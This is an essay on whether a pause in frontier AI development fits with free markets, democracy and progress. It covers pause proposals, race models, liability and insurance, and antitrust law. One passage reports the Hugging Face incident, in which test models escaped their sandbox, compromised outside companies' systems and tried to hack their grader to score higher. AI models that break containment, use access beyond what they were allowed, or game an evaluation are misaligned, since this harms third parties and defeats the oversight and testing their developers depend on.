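# Is a pause in AI development compatible with market competition, democracy and technological progress?

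## What would a pause in AI development be, and who has proposed one?

A pause in AI development, or moratorium, is a temporary stop to a defined kind of AI work, with a date or condition for restarting. Most proposals would pause the training of the largest general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and software agents, and leave existing products on the market. The idea became widely known in March 2023 through an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on extreme risks from technology. Three years later, the heads of several leading AI companies were also calling for slower progress, though they mostly preferred the word "pacing".

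Critics answer that such restraint conflicts with free markets, bypasses democratic decision-making and holds back progress. Defenders see collective restraint as an ordinary use of government. The strength of each objection depends on what would be stopped and who would stop it.

### What would stop

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. A ban is a prohibition with no set end. A pause is in practice a ban if nobody can meet the condition for ending it. Matthew Barnett made this point in a 2023 debate summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, citing the halt to above-ground nuclear tests and various restrictions on genetic engineering, which began as temporary measures and became permanent.

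A pause would usually target frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Nobody knows how capable a model will be until someone has built it, so rule-makers instead use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train the model, which they can estimate beforehand from the chips and the running time. Participants in the 2023 debate roughly agreed on what a working pause would look like. Governments would forbid models above some level of training compute, such as that of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship at the time. Smaller models would stay legal or go to a regulator, and states would enforce the limit by tracking high-performance chips.

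However, a compute threshold would have to fall every year to keep covering models of the same capability, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the same debate, also expected companies to design around whatever definition the law used.

By 2026 attention had moved from the size of AI models to how companies build them. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the work of building more capable AI systems. A model writes software and analyses experiments for its successor, the successor does the same work better, and people contribute less each time. Shivam, in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, describes humans as still firmly in control of this process, though the leading laboratories are handing over more and more of it to AI. In June 2026 Anthropic,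 which makes the Claude models, disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Writing code is only one part of research, so the figure does not mean that 80% of the process is automated, but it does explain why newer proposals focus on automated research rather than model size.

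### Who would stop it

People use the word "pause" for four different things: a company stopping on its own, rival companies agreeing to stop, a national law forcing companies to stop, and states binding one another by treaty. Much of the public argument goes wrong because people use an objection to one kind of pause against all four.

The standard objection to one company pausing alone is that its rivals will not stop. Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player would be better off if everybody held back, but any player who holds back alone loses to the rest. The objection is serious if a pause relies on one company's voluntary restraint, but it does not apply to domestic competition under a law that binds every laboratory in the country, because domestic rivals would have to stop too.

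An agreement among the companies would also solve that problem, but it would raise a legal one. Agreements between competitors to produce or release less than they otherwise would, known as output restrictions, are suspect under competition law. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he wants an antitrust waiver. A company that decides on its own to halt a training run needs no waiver, because it has made no agreement with anyone. A legislature can also order a halt without one, because it is not a competitor in the market.

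If a national law stops AI laboratories in the United States, Chinese laboratories can carry on, as American companies and policymakers fear. The same objection applies to any purely domestic measure, including one that Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues for, according to Outlook India: the authority to intervene in risky deployments. The objection does not apply in the same way to a treaty that China has signed and whose compliance others can check. Signatories of Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a 2026 campaign led by online video creators, call for a global slowdown through international agreements.

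The problem with a treaty is verifying compliance. The New Indian Express compares it with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because other countries could not detect underground tests from a distance. A data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. This is a strong objection to a treaty that relies on satellites, but a much weaker one to a domestic rule, since a government can send an inspector into the building.

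### The letter of 2023 and the statement of 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium, so the letter combined two of the four forms, an agreement first and then the law. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The signatories said they did not want to halt AI development in general, and they cited human cloning and gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more dangerous or more transmissible) as technologies that society had already paused. The letter gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

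No laboratory followed the call for a pause. Companies kept accelerating and spent vast sums on infrastructure, as Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* notes, although governments began to treat AI as more urgent.

Later that year the organisers of the debate mentioned above could not find anyone to defend the six-month version, even among people who had signed the letter and feared that AI might destroy the world. Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons. Companies would probably need more than six months to prepare for their next large training run anyway. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers could make one large advance when it ended instead of a series of small ones (known as compute overhang). And the companies most likely to comply were the ones that cared most about safety.

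Some participants therefore wanted to save the pause until just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the best models to study, and to make it as long as the lead over the nearest rival allowed. If China were two years behind, the West could stop for slightly less than two years. But nobody may know when that moment has come or how long the lead is. David Manheim proposed tying the pause to an institution, so that development would resume once a regulator comparable to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was operating. Others thought only a total stop would be enough. Several objections to the 2023 letter thus apply to a short, fixed pause at an arbitrary date, but not to a pause with a better-chosen start and end.

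Amodei later took a similar view of the 2023 idea. He thinks a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones, and he asks what anyone would have done with the extra time.

The second landmark proposal came on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), when the Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Under the statement, the prohibition should stay in place until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon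 and Prince Harry. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted over 50,000 signatories, and the institute's website later showed about 134,000.

On the definitions above, this proposal is a pause because it has conditions for lifting, though newspapers called it a ban. It is very open-ended, since it sets no date and doesn't say who would certify the consensus or measure the buy-in. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, as saying that it is neither a ban nor even a moratorium "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That reading is generous to the text, because a developer who wanted to build superintelligence immediately would be prohibited from doing so. In one respect, the statement covers far less than the 2023 letter,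 because it would leave companies free to train any model that falls short of superintelligence.

### The summer of 2026

Until 2026, pressure for a pause came mainly from outside the AI laboratories. On 4 June that year, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing, according to Axios. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, by Metz and Ghaffary, quotes the company as wanting the world to have an option "to slow or temporarily pause" dangerous work. Anthropic was not proposing an immediate pause.

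The Hugging Face incident followed in July, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had cut the models off from the internet and reduced their safeguards for the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, got onto the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. Axios names a second outside victim, Modal Labs, and describes the attacks as an effort to score higher on the evaluation. Amodei stresses that the models also tried to hack the program that graded them.

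Nobody was hurt, and Amodei himself calls the economic damage minimal. He is alarmed because he thinks a more capable swarm of agents, equally misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend), might within six to twelve months take over much of the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's untested forecast. The incident is better evidence that rules applying only when a company releases a product can come too late, because it happened inside a company, with a model that no customer had ever used. This gives some support to proposals to restrain training and internal testing.

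OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training. OpenAI stopped without waiting for a rival or a regulator, which is somewhat at odds with what many in the industry were claiming that same month, that no laboratory could realistically stop alone. Perhaps the claim is true only of long pauses. A company that has just lost control of its own test has private reasons to pause for a while, and those reasons fade once it has fixed the fault.

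A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that companies and countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each is under pressure not to slow down by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*), and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording.

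In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi points out that the signatories ask only for the groundwork for a future intervention, which allowed people who think it is too early to slow anything to sign. The breadth of support therefore shows that many insiders want a way to slow AI development, but not that they agree on when to use it. Some, such as OpenAI's Leo Gao, went well beyond the letter in their personal comments.

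Amodei's essay of September 2026 went further than the letter, since he argued that companies must slow the growth of capabilities now. He was careful to add that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside the bank's staff. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
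2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The New Indian Express counts four levels of ambition here, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause.

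The plan includes most of the forms of restraint, from a company acting alone to action by states. It also blurs the distinction between pacing and pausing. Its strongest measure is a full pause, yet in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" while outlining legislation to slow it. The two positions can be reconciled if the full pause is a remote contingency, but critics who treat Amodei as an advocate of a pause have some basis for doing so.

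Altman promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators as well. Elon Musk endorsed the essay but doubted that research would slow, and thought companies might instead withhold new capabilities from the public. President Trump refused, and Alberto quotes his reason in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as "whoever wins AI wins".

### Three objections

The market objection to a pause is that in a free economy nobody decides how fast an industry should improve its product. Firms guess what buyers will want, investors back those guesses with their own money, and those who guess badly lose money. A pause replaces all of these judgements with one, made without a market price for the delay. If the companies agree on a pause together, they are acting as a cartel. If the government imposes one at their request, there is still reason for suspicion. The economist George Stigler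 argued half a century ago that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them, and the companies now asking for a slower race include the leaders. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Ordinary savers would also bear part of the cost of a pause. By Axios' figures, roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and a third of American wealth is in the same shares.

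The democratic objection to a pause is that the people calling for one have no mandate to decide. In 2023 the signatories wrote that such decisions must not fall to "unelected tech leaders", but nobody elected the signatories either, nor the employees and chief executives who took up the cause in 2026. The elected US president has rejected the idea. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's argument that legislation is slow and that companies should meanwhile set standards among themselves. This would let private firms settle a public question before any parliament has voted on it. Karpf, who favours regulation, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Leaving the decision to experts is not obviously better, because under the 2025 statement a lack of scientific consensus would keep the prohibition in force even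 if a large majority of voters wanted to go ahead. A treaty would also bind electorates that had no part in making it.

Critics who appeal to progress start from what advocates of slowing down themselves believe. Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of an illness for which a cure arrived a few years later. If he is even roughly right, a year's delay means a great many deaths. According to an Astral Codex Ten essay, hundreds of thousands of people have already died because of delays in the FDA's approval of new medicines. Critics also see other dangers in standing still. The same essay, whose author accepts short and carefully tailored pauses, puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, and the chance of catastrophe or steep social decline within a century, if AI never arrives, at more than 50%.

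## Do free-market principles rule out a pause?

The market objection to a pause starts from Hayek's argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the facts an economy depends on never come together in one place. Separate individuals hold them only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge." Planners, however clever, cannot work out the best use of a country's resources because nobody can give them the data. Prices guide much of that use instead. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without having to learn why.

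Anyone who orders a pause in AI development faces the same difficulty. They would need to know how a year's delay would affect a hospital waiting for better diagnostic software, how much it would cost investors who had planned around the next model, and how much safety researchers would learn in the meantime. This is a strong argument against an authority that tries to find the right speed for a whole industry. It is weaker against a ban on one dangerous practice, and Hayek did not use it to rule out such bans. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he accepted that banning certain poisonous substances was compatible with competition, as long as the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

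Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, turned a similar view of knowledge into a rule for technology policy. He argues that governments should allow experiments with new technologies unless opponents make a compelling case that they will do serious harm to society, and that people can deal with other problems as they appear. He opposes the precautionary principle, which he describes as holding back an invention until its developers prove that it will cause no harm. In a talk published as Technology Liberation Front's *does permissionless innovation even mean anything* (2017), he says that innovation is the most important influence on human well-being in the long run and that trial and error is a valuable way to learn. He therefore wants regulators to act on evidence of concrete harm, preferably after it has happened. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, he says that early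 planes, trains and cars were all risky, and that a strict rule of precaution would have banned them before anyone could make them safer.

In the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, Thierer and two co-authors applied this to the 2023 pause letter. They argued that civil rights law, consumer protection, the power to recall defective products and the ordinary courts could probably manage AI as actual problems arose. Bloomberg's editors, whom Thierer quoted with approval on the Technology Liberation Front blog, saw little harm in a brief, partial moratorium but expected it to grow into a general opposition to progress.

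Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote in September 2026 that people will not want agents that act against their wishes, so any laboratory that neglects alignment will fall behind. Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) also quotes him as saying that laboratories "face significant liability if their models cause harm". His evidence was that Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security without asking anyone else to wait. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, similarly argued that market pressure will hold companies to account if they release unsafe products, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

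The Muse delay shows that a company can slow down by itself, and no free-market principle forbids a firm from holding back its own product. The delay doesn't seem to have set Meta back much, since by October Forlini (2026) was describing the Muse models as frontier models in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*. But a laboratory can postpone a launch, as Meta did, and keep training stronger models in the meantime, so we can't infer much from the delay about whether it would give up capability research.

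The claim about customers holds for faults that the buyer sees and suffers from. If a software agent deletes its owner's files, the owner will switch to another, so the developer has good reason to fix the fault. But an agent that harms other people while doing exactly what its owner wants may sell very well. And the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in had no customers who could have switched to a competitor.

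### Costs that fall on outsiders

Economists call a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction an externality. Milton Friedman, who distrusted regulation, used the term "neighborhood effects" in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) for effects on third parties whom it is not feasible to charge or compensate. His example was a factory that pollutes a stream. The factory forces people downstream to exchange good water for bad, and they are too many and too scattered to bargain with the owner individually. Friedman thought that government could legitimately act in such cases. He added that intervention also harms third parties, partly by reducing their freedom, so a neighborhood effect is a reason to consider regulation but is not enough on its own to justify it.

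A catastrophe caused by AI would be a very large neighbourhood effect. Most of the people harmed would have no contract with the laboratory, and several billion of them cannot negotiate one. But outsiders also gain from AI. If a model helps to find a cure, patients and their families may receive far more value than the developer can charge for. An unregulated laboratory could therefore be moving either too slowly or too fast for society's good, and economists can't tell which from theory without estimates of both the harms and the benefits to outsiders.

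The usual market remedy for harm to outsiders is liability. A firm that must pay for the damage it does will count that damage among its costs and can use its own knowledge to decide how careful to be. But a firm cannot pay more than it has. A $10 billion judgment deters a company with $300 million in assets no more than a $300 million judgment would, and its shareholders lose only what they invested. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. This weakens Zuckerberg's appeal to liability in cases where the possible harm is greatest.

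### Why laboratories race towards a danger they can all see

Companies may take risks that threaten themselves as well as outsiders. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small model to explain why.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability matters more in the race than skipping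 precautions.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins. Each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less reason to care how safe its AI would be if it won.

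Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for two other cases, in which teams know their own capability or everybody's. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the three formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

More competitors increase the danger in every row. Allowing for rounding, so does knowing other teams' capabilities, because a leader who can see a rival close behind will cut safety to stay in front. Both findings have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams reduce the danger, since only weak teams cut safety and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's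 capability than only their own.

The finding about the number of teams is uncomfortable for a market economist, because more competition normally improves bad products. But the finding depends on the assumption that cutting safety helps a team win. Zuckerberg denies this, and if he is right that safer agents beat unsafe ones, the race to the bottom does not start. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also warns against concluding that competition always reduces safety, since liability and the value of reliable systems can change the outcome. Whether safety helps a team win probably depends on the kind of safety. Precautions that make a product more reliable help sell it, but months spent checking whether an unreleased model could escape its developer's control mostly look like delay.

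The model also leaves out outsiders. Its firms race even though, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, every firm gets a payoff of zero after a disaster.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind in the race were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that the choice also depended on what the opponent did. These findings came from exploratory analyses that were not preregistered, and the race was short, with risks that fell only on the players themselves, so they are weak evidence about how a large company behaves.

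*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) offers the best theoretical support for leaving the matter to the companies. It models two profit-maximising firms that can race, slow down, pause or resume at any moment while watching each other. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, they race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and both firms pace themselves without government intervention. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are stable, so the firms can be stuck in a race that neither prefers. In one numerical example, a firm in the lead earns 0.3448 (per unit of its initial profit) by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing down while its rival races on, so it keeps racing even though the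 difference is tiny.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm gains more by breaking the arrangement if it can develop a stronger model for months before its rival finds out. The 2013 model led to the seemingly opposite result, that knowledge is dangerous, because its teams choose their level of safety once and cannot react to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms can punish cheating by racing. Real laboratories have reacted to each other's releases for years, so the newer model is probably the better guide on this point, and it offers a market-friendly reason to want evaluators inside the companies.

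Each firm in this model counts only the loss of its own future profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took social losses into account. Because they don't, the firms keep racing when the danger falls mostly on other people.

### A worked example

An example with invented figures shows how these problems combine. Two laboratories each decide whether to race or pause. If both race, each earns 50. If one races alone, it earns 100 and the other earns nothing. If both pause, each earns 40. Every laboratory that races adds a 5% chance of a disaster, which would cost each laboratory 200 and outsiders 10,000.

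When both laboratories race, the chance of disaster is 10%, so each expects 50 − 20 = 30. If only one races, it expects 100 − 10 = 90, while the one that paused expects −10, because its rival's disaster can still hit it. Each laboratory therefore does better by racing, whether its rival pauses (90 instead of the 40 from a joint pause) or races (30 instead of −10). Both race and expect 30, although both would prefer the 40. Outsiders, who had no say, face an expected loss of 1,000.

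Now suppose that the law makes the laboratory that causes the disaster pay the outsiders in full. Racing then carries an additional expected cost of 5% of 10,000, which is 500. If the laboratory can pay only up to its assets of 300, the additional cost is 15. Expected payoffs under the three rules are as follows:

| Rule | Both race | One races alone: racer / pauser | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
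| No payment to outsiders | 30 each | 90 / −10 | 40 each |
| Payment in full (10,000) | −470 each | −410 / −10 | 40 each |
| Payment capped at assets (300) | 15 each | 75 / −10 | 40 each |

Under full payment, each laboratory does better by pausing, whatever its rival does, so the race ends without an agreement, a regulator or a moratorium. Under the cap, racing remains the better choice. For pausing to be better whatever its rival does, a laboratory would need to be able to pay more than 1,000, over three times what it owns.

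The example leaves out the benefits of AI to outsiders. If racing brought outsiders gains worth more than 1,020 in total, a joint pause would leave society worse off, even though both laboratories preferred it. Full liability would then stop work that ought to continue, because the laboratories would pay for harm to outsiders but get no credit for benefits to them.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to work out how much of a real race comes from harm that companies do not count and how much from the prize for coming first. In the model, three laboratories choose how much of their computing power goes to capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future value of all three, and each laboratory counts only its own third of the loss. Finishing earlier also improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize. The model covers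 the period between AI that can automate the engineering of machine learning and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Case in the model | Months taken | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 | 75% |
| No prize for speed | 55 | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 69 | 6% |

If the prize remains but each laboratory counts in full the danger it adds to the industry, the risk is 33%. The contest for the prize and the failure to count that danger in full both contribute to the difference between racing and the common rule, and their shares depend on which is removed first. Averaged over the two orders, the contest for the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. A law that made laboratories pay for one another's losses would therefore leave much of the race intact. The model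 leaves out losses to the general public, and a large enough bill for those could outweigh the prize, as in the example above.

These are calculations for a scenario. The 75% and the 18 months are judgments that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he sets the strength of the contest to produce the racing speed he assumes. Even for readers who reject these numbers, it is useful in designing a pause to know that delay reduces danger in the model because safety researchers keep learning while capability research slows. If they learned nothing, the racing laboratories would not choose to slow down, and a common rule would not require them to.

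### Liability, insurance and taxes compared with a pause

If the trouble is an unpaid cost, a free-market economist will normally want to put a price on it before forbidding anything.

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. No official has to choose the right speed for the industry, and a laboratory that finds a safer method keeps the savings. This should work well for damage of moderate size, such as a break-in at another company. In a catastrophe, the developer's assets may not cover the harm. Courts must also trace the damage to one developer, which could be hard if several parties had handled the system. The payment comes years after the decision to take the risk, and a bad enough disaster would leave nobody to sue.

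Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has suggested that courts could get round some of this by adding punitive damages when a system does modest harm that could easily have been much worse. In the example, a penalty of 300 would end the race if racing led to such an incident more than one time in six. The proposal depends on dangerous systems causing modest harm of this kind before they cause a disaster.

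Compulsory insurance directly addresses the problem that a laboratory's assets may not cover the harm it causes. If each laboratory in the example had to insure against the full loss of 10,000, a fair premium for racing would be 500, and no laboratory would race. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect. But a premium deters racing only if it rises with the risk the laboratory itself takes, and insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes to help them estimate that risk. Insurers would also need enough capital to pay the claim. For national or global losses, probably no private insurer has enough, and the government would then have to cover the rest, putting the risk back on taxpayers.

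One of the anonymous experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggests that AI developers form a mutual, an insurance company that its policyholders own. They would use it to police one another, share safety research and set minimum standards. In the example, if two laboratories pooled their assets of 300 and both raced, each would expect to lose 30 more, because it would pay for the other's disaster as well as its own. Their payoff from racing would fall to zero. Racing would still be the better choice for each laboratory separately, but the two would have a much stronger reason to agree on rules, and competition law would apply to that agreement.

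A tax on dangerous research also avoids the problem of limited assets, because the government collects it before anything goes wrong. In the example, any charge above 50 on a laboratory that races would end the race, and a laboratory with assets of 300 could pay that. But the government has to set the rate. A tax that is too low raises revenue without stopping the research, and companies competing for an enormous prize may pay even a high tax and continue. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that, when a regulator is unsure of firms' costs, a limit on quantity works better than a price if the damage rises steeply past some point. Advocates of a pause believe the damage from AI would rise this way. If the danger grows only gradually with capability, a tax is the better choice.

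Some less familiar options follow from Gan's model. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and in the model all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories would delay publication or keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read what they did publish. In the model, when the advantage of arriving first is half as decisive, the three laboratories take 29 months instead of 18, and the risk falls from 75% to 49%. Rules that make it easy for customers to switch to a later model might reduce this advantage, and economists who favour competition could support them. A windfall clause, under which a company promises in advance to give away much of any extraordinary profit, would reduce the reward for arriving first.

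Safety requirements alone reduce risk less than one might hope. In September 2026, six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of AI development. In Gan's model, forcing every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% lowers the risk only from 75% to 54%, because the laboratories respond by racing harder.

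A legal pause doesn't depend on setting a price, estimating damages or finding a defendant who can pay. It also binds domestic rivals, which in Gan's model slow only part of the way when one laboratory holds back alone. But a pause stops careful laboratories along with careless ones, and makes no use of what they know about which experiments are safe. It also gives a company no reward for finding a safer method unless the law lets the company resume work once it proves the method is safer.

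### Precaution and permission

In the worked example, leaving aside benefits to outsiders, a joint pause is worthwhile if each racing laboratory adds more than about a 0.1% chance of disaster. The case for a pause is overwhelming at 5%, while at 0.01% a pause is a waste. There is no record of past disasters to show which figure is closer to the truth. Supporters of permissionless innovation and supporters of the precautionary principle mainly disagree about what to do without that evidence.

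Lianos, in *Synthetic futures and competition law*, distinguishes risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from uncertainty, where they have no basis for the probabilities, and from ignorance, where they cannot even list the outcomes. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis was made for risk. It tends to go wrong in complex systems, where a small chance of enormous damage can matter more than all the usual outcomes, and where some damage cannot be undone. Lianos is writing about how competition authorities should treat new technologies, but the distinction applies just as well to safety.

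He also describes two versions of the precautionary principle. In the weak version, uncertainty about a serious danger does not normally justify doing nothing. In the strong version, regulators must act once the evidence of a threat passes some minimum. Thierer attacks a still stricter version, which demands proof that an invention will do no harm at all. Taken literally, it would forbid every new technology and also a pause, since supporters of a pause cannot prove that it won't delay a medicine that would have saved lives.

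Permissionless innovation has a different weakness. It relies on trial and error, which fails if a single error could be final. Trial and error made cars safer because crashes were visible and killed a limited number of people, so engineers could learn from them and improve the next model. Most uses of AI are like this, and the case for letting companies experiment with them is strong. But Thierer wants regulators to rely on evidence of concrete harm and disregard worst-case hypotheticals, and for a disaster that can happen only once, that evidence would come too late. The Hugging Face incident did little damage, but it makes the danger less hypothetical than it was in 2023.

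Thierer's rule is more flexible than his criticism of the 2023 letter suggests. He says it is not absolute, and that "a dose of precautionary policy" may sometimes be necessary if a rigorous analysis of benefits and costs supports it in a particular case. Lianos, from the other side, cites the view that precautions should be proportional to how plausible and severe the threat is, and he favours step-by-step measures so that regulators learn as they go. These positions overlap enough that a one-year stop to a single kind of research, such as AI systems training their own successors without human review, could satisfy both men if its supporters made the case for it and said what they expected to learn during the year. The 2025 statement on superintelligence could not satisfy Thierer, because its conditions for lifting the prohibition leave the burden of proof with the developers.

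## May competing AI companies lawfully agree to slow down?

In the worked example, both laboratories would be better off if they agreed to pause. In the United States, customers, states and the federal government could sue them over such an agreement, and the federal government could also prosecute. Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Nearly every business contract restrains trade in some way, so the Supreme Court has long read the act as covering only unreasonable restraints.

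Courts mostly use one of two methods to decide what is unreasonable. Under the rule of reason, they weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The plaintiff must show harm to competition in some market, the defendants can answer with benefits, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefits. Under the per se rule, courts condemn an agreement because of its type, without considering the reasons for it. This rule covers price fixing and agreements to divide customers or restrict output. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that most American antitrust cases fall under the rule of reason. The law firm Holland & Knight expects the choice between the two methods to decide any case about AI pacing.

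A joint pause looks much like an output restriction. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes it as, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Calling it pacing does not help much, since a cartel that cuts production by a tenth is as illegal as one that stops production entirely. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei's suggested limits on training compute, on the design of training runs and on the use of AI to improve AI would each raise the antitrust question separately.

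Courts do make exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court called restrictions on price and output typical of the agreements the Sherman Act was meant to stop. It still applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football games, because a sports league cannot exist unless competing teams agree on some rules. The NCAA lost even under that standard. Felstead reads the case as allowing the rule of reason for an industry that needs joint restraints to have a product at all, or for an arrangement that judges have little experience with. AI companies could reasonably claim that a pause is new to the courts, but they would have trouble claiming that they need one to have a product, because they already sell models without it.

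The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust suits, and a private plaintiff who wins recovers three times the loss. A company with the current administration's approval can therefore still lose a suit brought by a state or by its own customers.

### Two good causes that lost

The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbade members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would push engineers into cheap, careless designs that would hurt people. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the prediction was true. The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, so a defendant cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. It called the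 society's argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Cars, medicines and aircraft parts can also kill people if made carelessly, and the Court thought that an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the act.

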